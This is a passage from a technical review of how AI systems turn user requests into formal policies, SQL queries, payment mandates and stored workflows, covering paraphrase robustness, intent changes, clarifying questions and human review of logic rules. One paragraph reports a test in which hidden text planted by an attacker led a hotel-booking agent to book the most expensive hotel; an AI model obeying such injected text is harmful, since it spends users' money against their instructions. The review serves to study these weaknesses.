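| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

Requiring full agreement among translations prevented 17 wrong approvals, but it also prevented 148 correct ones. The service approved 14.9% of the valid answers, down from 28.0% with one translation.

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the Amazon service's strictest setting. They define this as the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. An employee who relies on an approval would care more that 5.6% of approvals were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended thinking, approved 622 valid answers, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The Amazon service is somewhat more reliable when it approves an answer, but it approves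 about a quarter as many valid ones. It also reports the rules behind its verdict, which a judge's opinion doesn't provide. Using the service probably makes sense where a wrong approval would have serious consequences and a person can handle the answers it doesn't approve.

Repeated translation can't correct the formal policy itself, because all three models translate into the same rules and terms. If those rules apply the tax to the wrong amount, the three translations can match and a wrong answer can still be approved. The policy can also lack terms it needs. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that compares several candidate translations of a requirement and refines them until they converge. It did very well on cleaned-up benchmarks, but on driving law its main limitation was a lack of basic terms for what the law describes. Comparing more candidates doesn't help if the necessary term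 is missing from all of them.

### What a signature on a mandate proves

Individuals also set policies for their agents, such as spending limits. In one FORGE test, a user wanted the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a certain price. An attacker used hidden text to tell the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. FORGE's policy had no rule for the user's price or rating conditions, so the booking went through in three of 4,745 attacked runs.

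The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides a standard place for such conditions. One question posed on its website is how a merchant can know that an agent's request reflects the user's true intent, free of errors and invented details. The protocol relies on "mandates", which Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes as signed digital contracts that serve as proof of a user's instructions.

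When Google's AP2 payment protocol launched, a user who wanted an agent to buy something later would sign an Intent Mandate. Vellum's *Google's AP2* explains that this mandate records price limits, timing and other conditions. For example, a user could have an agent buy concert tickets when they go on sale at midnight. Once the conditions are met, the agent can complete the purchase without asking again. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for paying for it. It also explains how both can serve as evidence in a dispute.

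Suppose a user asks for "two tickets, up to $200", and the agent prepares a mandate with a limit of $200 per ticket. The user signs it, and the agent buys two tickets at $180 each. The signature ties the user's key to the mandate's exact text, but it can't show that the user noticed the words "per ticket", or that the user had meant $200 for both.

In a dispute, the signature could even count against the user, because the merchant can show that the purchase was within the signed limit. If the original request were kept with the signed conditions, whoever settles the dispute could at least see that "up to $200" had become "up to $200 per ticket".

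## What happens when the wording, the situation or the user's wishes change?

A compiled rule or a signed mandate fixes one reading of a request. Later, someone may ask for the same thing in different words or use the same words in a new situation, or the user may want something else. A system can handle one of these changes well and another badly.

### Asking the same question in different words

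Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, tested how well models handle reworded questions. They had a model write new versions of questions from Spider, a widely used set of database questions, based on each question's reference query. On the new versions, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell most on queries that combine several tables or contain other queries, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026).

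Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since people reviewed only a sample. If one in ten did, that alone would lower the larger model's score by about eight points. But the smaller model's score fell twice as much on the same questions, so bad paraphrases can't explain the whole drop.

Memorization may explain part of it, since Spider has been public since 2018 and models may have seen its questions in training. *SPENCE* (2026) looks for signs of this by ranking paraphrases by how much their grammar differs from the original. Accuracy falls as the grammar diverges, although annotators found distant paraphrases about as faithful as close ones. If models do remember the original questions, the lower scores better predict how they will handle a new user's request.

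In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the structure of the queries instead of their answers. They had each model write ten queries for every wording of 200 questions and noted the most common structure. At least one paraphrase changed that structure for 180 questions with GPT-5-mini and 39 with Gemini 3 Pro. Listing the database's tables and columns in a different order changed it for fewer questions, 128 and 13 respectively. Chance probably accounts for some of GPT-5-mini's changes, because its queries also varied a lot when the wording stayed the same.

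Queries with different structures often give the same answer, but not always. Suppose someone asks who made the largest payment in November, and two customers tied at $900. A query that sorts the payments and takes the top row returns one customer, while a query that looks for everyone who paid the maximum returns both. If rewording the question makes the model switch from one query to the other, the answer changes without an error message.

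Consistency is also a poor measure of fidelity. In *GLARE* (2026), a small model trained to translate one narrow kind of question gave the same result across paraphrases in 94.1% of tests, while a baseline that only matched fixed text patterns scored 95.0%. In a clearer case from *LTLGuard* (2026), a model translated requirements such as "every message is eventually delivered" into temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. For one group of rewordings, it scored two-thirds for consistency even though every translation was wrong.

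### Rewording a theorem

Translation into Lean is also sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that close paraphrases affected both the meaning of the output and whether it compiled. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded theorems by fixed rules, such as replacing "if" with "whenever", to find out which effect matters more. They conclude that most inconsistencies came from code that failed to compile, a failure that is easy to notice. In one case, a small rewording led the model to write `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`, the name in Lean's library.

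Their percentages conflict, however. They report that the two translations were equivalent in 19% to 56% of pairs, but that both compiled in only 7% to 21%, even though a pair that failed to compile was supposed to count as inconsistent. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the figures.

One of their examples of a harmful paraphrase seems to be the reverse. The theorem is that the remainders after division by n, for n greater than 1, do not form a group under multiplication. When the request began "Prove that", OpenAI's o3 wrote the first conclusion below. When it began "We show that", o3 wrote the second:

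```lean
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))
∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1
```

The first translation is false because it means that *no* operation makes the remainders a group, and addition does. The second means that some remainder has no multiplicative inverse, which is why the remainders are not a group under multiplication. The rewording therefore appears to have produced the faithful translation. Feng, Lou and Sharma count the second as a failure because it is weaker than the first, which matches the benchmark's faulty reference.

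### Does a stricter format help?

A designer might try to avoid these problems by having people write their requests in a fixed format. In August 2026, Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, reported a randomized experiment on this idea. The material was five simplified accounts based on psychological theories, each presented either as connected prose or as labelled lines. An invented statement in the two formats would look like this:

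```
With the source's reliability held constant, if the evidence
gets stronger, then confidence rises.

HOLD FIXED: the source's reliability
INTERVENE: the evidence gets stronger
REQUIRED DIRECTION: confidence rises
```

Two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned each account into a program of 11 equations. Each of the experiment's 16 blocks used both formats, both models and all five accounts, for a total of 320 programs. Panossian fixed the criteria for success in advance, and random numbers from a public source then determined where each format went.

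The outcome was how similarly the two models' programs behaved. Software changed the programs' inputs, recorded how their outputs responded, and calculated the distance d between the two models' programs for the same account. The effect of the format in each block was

M = 2 × (d for prose − d for labelled lines) / (d for prose + d for labelled lines)

A positive M means the labelled lines made the programs more alike. Panossian required an average M of at least 0.15, and in a single block that value means the distance was about 14% shorter.

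The experiment did not support the hypothesis. When the software changed one input at a time, the format had no clear effect. When it changed two inputs together, M averaged 0.52 in one analysis and 0.07 in another, which used ranks instead of raw values. In a single block, those values would mean distances about 41% and 7% shorter. Success required M to average at least 0.15 in both analyses, and the plan gave no way to decide which estimate of the effect's size was better.

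A second measure tested whether a program resembled the other model's program for the same account more than that model's programs for the other four. The scores were between 0.469 and 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and the target was 0.80. So the two models' programs for the same account were about as similar as their programs for different accounts. The setup may partly explain this, because each equation had to combine six terms from a menu of 823, and the models ran at a temperature that allows a lot of random variation. Three models had similar success rates with ARTIC's compiled procedures, but those procedures spelled out the steps in detail.

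Even a positive result would have shown only that the models agreed with each other, because Panossian did not measure whether either program was faithful to the theory.

### Reusing a workflow in a new situation

The system can also change while the wording stays the same. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) arranged the same data in different but logically equivalent sets of tables. Models wrote substantially different queries for each arrangement, and the answers differed too. If the accounts department split its payments file into one table for bills and another for transfers, the request about late payments could return a different list, even though the payments were the same.

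A stored workflow avoids a fresh interpretation each time, but someone has to decide when it applies. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that builds workflows from records of past agent runs. It groups runs that seem to have the same purpose and removes retries and unnecessary lookups. It makes one step depend on another only if the later step uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. Ordinary software handles whatever can be determined from the records, and a model makes the remaining choices.

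One of El Yadouni and Li's workflows requests money through the payment app Venmo. Three past runs had used 34 calls to the apps involved, while the workflow needs 11 if the user is already logged in. They tested it by limiting it to the ways of finding a recipient used in two of the runs, then trying it on the third. It passed 15 of 21 tests. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends and neither of the two runs had searched the phone's contacts. The workflow stopped without requesting any money, which is a reasonable way to fail. The test relied on handwritten rules to interpret the requests, so it doesn't measure the compiler alone.

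In that case the workflow could detect that something was missing, but there is no such warning if the system picks the wrong workflow. TraceCompiler compares the text of a new request with the kinds of request it has workflows for, and runs a stored workflow if the similarity is high enough. Otherwise, an agent handles the request from scratch. Missing a good match therefore leads to one ordinary agent run, but a false match may result in the wrong procedure being carried out.

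Suppose the company has stored the workflow for "email customers whose November payment was late", and someone asks the system to "email customers whose November *refund* was late". If the system wrongly matched this request to the stored workflow, it would send reminders to people who had paid late, and the customers waiting for refunds would hear nothing. Every step would be valid, and the log would show a successful run.

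El Yadouni and Li recommend a cautious threshold for this reason, but they did not measure how often the system chooses the wrong workflow. This is a serious gap because one workflow ends by asking somebody for money.

TraceCompiler is stricter about steps that it can't undo. In another set of runs, agents took songs from a to-do list and changed a Spotify playlist, but the records did not show whether they had added or removed the songs. A wrong guess would have done the opposite of what the user wanted, so the compiler did not produce a workflow. The agents had presumably known which change to make, but that information was lost when software standardized the logs and merged "show playlist", "add song" and "remove song" into one action.

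In TraceCompiler, escalation can mean handing the request to a general agent, refusing to build a workflow, or stopping before the final step, so a person doesn't always take over. In the compiled Venmo workflow, a model still chooses how to find the recipient. El Yadouni and Li say that irreversible actions call for further approval.

Workflows can also go out of date. An agent that reads a service's documentation each time may notice changes and adapt. A workflow that skips this lookup to save time may do the wrong thing without raising an error. TraceCompiler does not monitor for such changes.

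### When a withdrawn filter survives

An intent change happens when a user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment. Adding a condition doesn't count, because everything the user asked for before still applies. Researchers often call intent changes "intent drift", which is different from semantic drift, which happens in translation.

Suppose an employee asks for customers who paid late in November and whose bill was over $500. The employee then asks the system to leave out anyone a colleague has already phoned. This adds a condition, and the system writes:

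```sql
SELECT email FROM payments
WHERE due BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
  AND arrived > due
  AND amount > 500
  AND phoned = 'no'
```

After seeing the list, the employee says, "Actually, include the smaller bills too." The system should remove the filter `amount > 500`, but it keeps the filter and sorts the list by amount. If Bea's bill was $300, she should be on the new list, but the query still excludes her. The query runs without error, and the employee sees a believable list of customers who paid late.

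TIDE-Bench, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, detects such cases by splitting each query into a set of commitments. These include its filters, output columns, grouping, sorting and row limits. For the example, the sets are:

| Commitment | Before the change | Correct new query | Faulty new query |
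|---|---|---|---|
| Return the email address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Due in November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrived after the due date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount over $500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not yet phoned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sort by amount | No | No | Yes |

Let S be the set of commitments before the change and T the set after it. An intent change has occurred when S is not contained in T, meaning that at least one earlier commitment is missing from T. The correct query meets this condition because it omits one earlier commitment. The faulty query keeps every earlier commitment and adds a new one, so it represents the employee's message as an addition.

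Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 514 conversations in which the user changed one part of a request. Every model dropped one or more earlier commitments in at least 94.9% of conversations, which the researchers count as recognizing the change. But the new query gave the right result in only 45% to 55% of conversations. For ten of the 12 models, removing a filter was harder than replacing a value or changing the output, even though removing a filter leaves the simplest query. Liu and colleagues think the difficulty is working out which commitment the user has withdrawn.

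The recognition test is lenient, because a query passes if it drops any commitment. If the faulty query had also replaced `arrived > due` with `paid > due`, it would have passed with the $500 filter still in place. The rate of correct results may understate how well models handle intent changes, because many of the queries are difficult even without one. In a separate check, Gemini 3 Flash answered only 51.2% of a larger pool of the original questions correctly, without any conversation. The questions also come from BIRD, where many reference answers are faulty. So intent changes can't account for the whole gap of more than 40 points between the two rates.

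A model can also apply a user's change correctly to a query that was already wrong. In one conversation, a user asked which coaches had "disappointing seasons" between 2000 and 2010. The benchmark's intended meaning was the team's record over the full season, but two models used the coach's own record. When the user asked for all years instead, both models correctly removed the dates but still used the coach's own record.

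### Keeping a list of current goals

A better test compares a conversation in which the user's request changes with a single message that states the final request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with IntentFlux, a benchmark of tasks in programming, mathematics, databases, summarizing and tool use. IntentFlux represents the user's intent as a list of goals. Each message can add, delete or replace a goal, so it is always clear which goals are current. The benchmark includes withdrawn goals only if obeying them would change the grade.

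Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when they were given the final request in one message. They solved between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations.

To test whether long conversations are difficult even when the request stays the same, Zhang and colleagues ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. It received the full request at the start, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for conversations of the same length with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the average loss, although on the mathematics problems the control scored no better than the conversations with changes. Those conversations also revealed the request bit by bit, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the changes themselves.

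The same paper introduces StateForge, which tries to repair the problem. After each message, a model updates a list of current goals and removes any earlier conclusions that depended on a withdrawn goal. StateForge then places the list just before the user's latest message. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two systems that shorten the conversation, Deep Agents and OpenHarness:

| What the model received | Average score |
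|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| The conversation, managed by Deep Agents | 0.354 |
| The conversation, managed by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |

Shortening the conversation helped little or not at all, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one. StateForge helped more, but its list may not be the reason. In a separate run with matched computing budgets, an ordinary recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that chance could easily explain.

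Even a perfect list of the current goals recovered less than half of the loss, apparently because the model still had the old conversation and continued to use parts of it. It may therefore help to give the model the list without the conversation, although mistakes in the list would then be harder to catch. For a database request, this would mean writing each new query from the current commitments instead of editing the previous one.

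### How realistic are the simulated users?

Both benchmarks use language models to play the user, and these simulators mostly follow their instructions. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 messages and found that 96% expressed the planned change correctly. In TIDE-Bench, 92.4% of the reviewed conversations were accepted by at least three of five human annotators. These checks show that the conversations make sense, but not that real users would behave this way.

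Small choices in how the user is simulated can hide the problem. In a test where an agent handled tasks such as deliveries, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the request never changed and 0.594 when it did. When the simulated user restated the complete final request at the end, the score was 0.720. Some real users restate what they want, but many probably assume the system has kept up.

The simulated changes may also be unusually clear. Liu and colleagues told the model that wrote them to use phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "scratch that". They inserted each change after the system's first query, whatever that query contained, and the benchmark already specified the new query. Real users often react to the results they see and may not yet know what they want instead. The employee might say only "this list looks short", without mentioning the $500 filter or remembering that they asked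 for it.

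## When does asking the user help?

When the employee says only "this list looks short", the system can guess what is wrong or ask. A question helps only if the user knows the answer and different answers would lead to different results. Each question also interrupts the user, so the system has to choose which ones to ask, and software can do part of the choosing.

### Choosing a question that splits the candidates

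*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks the user about examples instead of wording. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests for a request, and software runs every test on every program. The user then sees one test and says whether its output is right. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and can ask about another test.

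To pick the test, the software counts the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it:

score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

An even split scores 1. A test that every program passes scores 0.

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. Suppose the model has written ten programs (the counts are invented):

| What the program returns | Programs | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
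|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared number once | 5 | [2,3] | [2] |
| Each shared number as often as both lists contain it | 3 | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Every item in the first list that is also in the second | 2 | [2,3] | [2,2] |

In Lahiri's example, the user agrees that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], but rejects [2,2] as the result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. The "yes" removes none of these ten programs, because they all return [2,3]. The "no" removes five and leaves only those that return each number once. If the user had accepted [2,2], five programs would also have remained, but TiCoder could have asked another question, because three of them return [2] for [2,2] and [2], while two return [2,2].

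An even split halves the field whatever the user says. More generally, if a share p of n programs pass, and the user says "yes" with probability p, the expected number left is

n × (p² + (1 − p)²)

A question that splits ten candidate programs evenly leaves five, while one that splits them nine to one leaves 8.2 on average. Five questions that each split the remaining programs evenly would cut 100 programs to about three.

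A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' examples, the top-ranked test gave a function an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it was 8/11, or 0.73. The intended function divides by zero on an empty list, so the test has no right answer and TiCoder can't discard any of the programs.

Early results came from simulated users who always answered correctly. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reported that accuracy rose from 48% to 70% with one question and to 85% with up to five. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because stronger models have less to gain. In the 2024 simulations, five yes-or-no answers raised accuracy on short Python tasks from 15% to 54% for CodeGen-6B, a small model, and from 70% to 83% for GPT-4-turbo.

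### A study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with people. Nine of the 15 participants were academics and six worked in industry, though Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks from a benchmark, and in each task had to decide which of five generated programs was correct, if any. In one task, they saw all five programs straight away. In another, they first judged whether two tests were right, and in the third, they first wrote the expected output for two tests. Software then removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

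| | No tests | Judging two tests | Writing two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported cognitive load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both falls in cognitive load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

The effect may well be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose tests they knew would remove one or two wrong programs. Participants who answered correctly therefore had fewer programs to read, whereas in ordinary use some answers will not remove any. Each percentage also comes from only 15 attempts.

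Participants also made mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0, and everyone who was asked whether 0 was right said yes. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would have accepted 3 if the test had listed it as the output. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program and keep only wrong ones, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

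### When every program makes the same mistake

TiCoder can find a useful question only if the candidate programs disagree. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a request to remove repeated connections from a network, which is ambiguous in the same way as "remove duplicates". DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs, and all 20 kept one copy of each connection. The user wanted every copy of a repeated connection removed, and the request included an example showing this. Because the programs agreed, a system like TiCoder would have had no useful question to ask.

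In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models write ten programs for each of several hundred short tasks, in versions made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the version, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, and all ten were wrong in the same way on 23% to 55% of the tasks.

They then simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed. Accuracy on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original wording. For 23% of these tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything. This share ranged from 11% to 50% across all the collections they tried.

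Even when the model generates a question for the user, the question covers only differences between the model's own programs. If two programs share an error but treat an empty list differently, the question will be about empty lists, and the shared error will remain. The conversation ends when the programs agree, so the user gets no sign that anything is still wrong.

Writing more programs helps a little. If the model produces some other reading 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten programs will contain it. For a 95% chance of producing a reading that turns up 1% of the time, the model would have to write about 300 programs, which would cost roughly a dollar per task by Richter and Papadakis' estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Writing more programs can't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

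In the payments example, suppose some candidate plans use the date a customer paid and others use the date the money arrived. These plans give different results for Ali's row, so the system could ask: "Ali paid on 9 November for a bill due on the 10th, but the money arrived on the 12th. Should Ali get a reminder?" The employee could answer that without reading a filter condition. If every plan uses the arrival date, the system doesn't ask, and Ali gets the reminder.

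Repeated translation exposes some ambiguities. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that a model translated 64 requirements for dialysis equipment into logic five times each, and that a solver found conflicting translations for 12 of them. After clarification, all the translations agreed. The model may still have misread some of the other 52 requirements the same way all five times.

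### Looking for open questions directly

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes a system that deliberately writes programs to disagree, instead of relying on chance. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two programs meant to differ only there, and software keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. For example, "return the n-th term" leaves open whether counting starts at zero or one. For the sequence 5, 8, 11 and the input 1, one program would return 5 and the other 8. The user picks a result, and the system saves the choice as a test for later code.

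Mitsui tested this method with two models on 40 tasks, each with one known ambiguity. The method produced an example that resolved the ambiguity correctly for 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other. Ordinary generated tests are a poor substitute, since 43% of 600 test suites contained no test that distinguished the two readings. Mitsui didn't compare the method with TiCoder, and real requests usually have more than one ambiguity.

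Deciding which points to raise is harder. When Mitsui had a model look for ambiguities in the requirements, it found the known ambiguity in all 30 reviews, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of all points concerned the known one. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) similarly found that models tend to label even clear requirements ambiguous when asked directly whether they are.

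*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to filter out needless questions. The system collects many possible questions and drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, a model writes three programs for one plausible answer and three for another. The system keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on some input and at least two of the three programs in each group agree with each other. This makes the system less likely to ask the user about a difference caused by a bug in one program.

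They tested it on a benchmark the same team had built. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, had deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems and written down the questions that would recover them. The test also included 80 complete problems, on which any question was needless. These are averages over four models:

| Method | Questions that hit a missing detail | Missing details found |
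|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 42% | 19% |
| ClarifyGPT, which asks when programs disagree | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA found twice as many missing details as a model asking questions without it, but more than half of its questions did not identify a missing detail. The better questions barely improved the code. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete problems with CONTRA and 62.5% without it. One possible reason is that the problems are public, so the models may have memorized some of the deleted details.

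### Do agents notice that something is missing?

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent edits software or operates other tools, because the agent acts on it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software issues, had GPT-4o shorten them, and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Agents that had to ask questions resolved up to 74% more issues than they did with the short versions alone. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

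Left to choose, most agents asked at the wrong times. In this table, a needless question is one about a complete issue, and a missed one is a shortened issue that the agent didn't ask about:

| Model | Told it may ask: needless | Told it may ask: missed | Told asking is critical: needless | Told asking is critical: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
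| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement helped Claude, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In the *ClarifyCodeBench* tests, it helped models write code from complete requirements but did little to improve their questions. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

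Asking more often isn't always better. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed information from tasks for tool-using agents and let the agents question a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.8, but their success rates rose about as much, by 32 and 31 points.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When it was told the user was sitting there waiting, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about half as much progress per question as the first 124.

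Agents often ask late or not at all. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When agents did ask, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

The newest models still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents working for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of its attempts at information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The simulated users also made mistakes, contradicting the task in 9% of their answers.

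Success rates can hide this problem, because an agent may guess correctly. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which a request could refer to more than one item on a website. Four agents together succeeded in 78 of 112 attempts. In 69 of those successes, the agent picked the right item while at least two were still plausible. Only three successes came after the agent received an answer that resolved the ambiguity. Guessing was sensible if the agents were good at identifying the likelier item, but a user who meant a less likely one would have got the wrong item without warning.

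### A default, a question or a refusal?

Pu and colleagues rate each missing detail by whether the task would fail without it and whether the agent could guess it. They leave the cost of interrupting people for later work. A simple rule that includes it is to ask when

r × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the default is wrong, L is the cost of that mistake, r is the chance that the user's answer prevents it, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the employee didn't mean the arrival date, that wrongly chasing a customer costs 30 minutes of apologies, and that the employee can settle the question 90% of the time. The question is then worth up to 0.9 × 0.4 × 30, or about 11 minutes, and it takes perhaps one. The order of the addresses is even more uncertain, but nothing depends on it, so the system should just pick one.

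The rule can fail when the model underestimates p. If all the model's candidates share the same misreading, it will estimate p near zero, and under the rule it won't ask the user.

Sometimes the missing information is already available, so the agent doesn't need to guess or ask. In the Ambig-SWE tests, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code before asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek often asked for implementation details that a user was unlikely to know. *iPrefBench* (2026) adds tasks in which the agent can infer a missing preference from the user's history. Requiring agents to go through a round of questions there raised their success rate but lowered the share of questions that were necessary.

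A default is reasonable if the user finds out about it and can easily undo it. Fang and colleagues also turned CONTRA into an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that lists, after the work is done, the choices the agent made where the request left something open. In one case, a developer asked the agent to support the Brotli compression format, and it enabled every format that another library detected. The add-on pointed this out, so the developer could restrict the change to Brotli. On 40 small tasks, 3% of the choices in Claude Code's own reports came with an explanation of what was left open, what the agent had done and what it could have done instead. With the add-on, 46% did. A language model graded the reports, and the study didn't measure whether developers read them or caught more mistakes.

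Refusing makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and nobody available knows the answer, as with the playlist workflow that TraceCompiler declined to build. Suppose the accounts employee asks the system to charge late fees instead of sending reminders, but doesn't know whether the contracts go by the date of payment or the date of arrival. Asking the employee again would only produce a guess. The system could still prepare the list of charges, mark Ali's as disputed, and hold them all until someone has read the contracts.

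## Can people review a formal account of their own intent?

Many systems ask users to approve a formal representation before it runs. Approval protects users only if they can work out what the representation allows. Researchers have tested this mostly with temporal logic, and people did poorly even on short rules.

### Checking rules for a robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home without running into a red opponent. Red opponents never move. An invented rule of this kind, for one robot, looks like this:

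```
    G[0,10]  (distance to red > 1)
and F[0,15]  (at the flag)
and F[15,30] (at home)
```

`G` means the condition holds at every step in the range, and `F` means it holds at some step. Participants had to say whether every plan that follows the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rule. Here some plans could lose, because the rule keeps the robot away from red only until step 10. A robot could run into red at step 12 without breaking the rule.

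Each participant judged 30 rules. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People usually judged valid rules correctly but usually misjudged rules that allowed a loss, and catching such faulty rules is a reviewer's main job. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped checking once they had imagined one winning plan.

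Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. In English, the first line above would read "at every step from 0 to 10, the robot is more than one square from red", and the reader would still have to notice that nothing covers step 11.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject best were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the approval is correct.

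The game was new to everyone, and people may do better with rules about their own work. But the participants were given a simple, explicit goal, which users often lack. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone other than the authors.

### Making reviewers show their work

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried teaching by active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Participants judged ten rules for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player.

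One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two first had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active learning | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Active learning | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
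| Active learning with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). The groups were so small that the study could have missed a benefit of several points. Still, drawing paths took nearly twice as long without a clear improvement.

The accuracy figures of 45% in the first experiment and 65% in the second can't be compared directly. The first offered three answers and the second only two, so guessing would score about 33% and 50%. People beat those figures by 12 and 15 points. Hurley and colleagues also left the eight people who gave up out of the accuracy figures. The rules in their experiment were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49, and the game was different.

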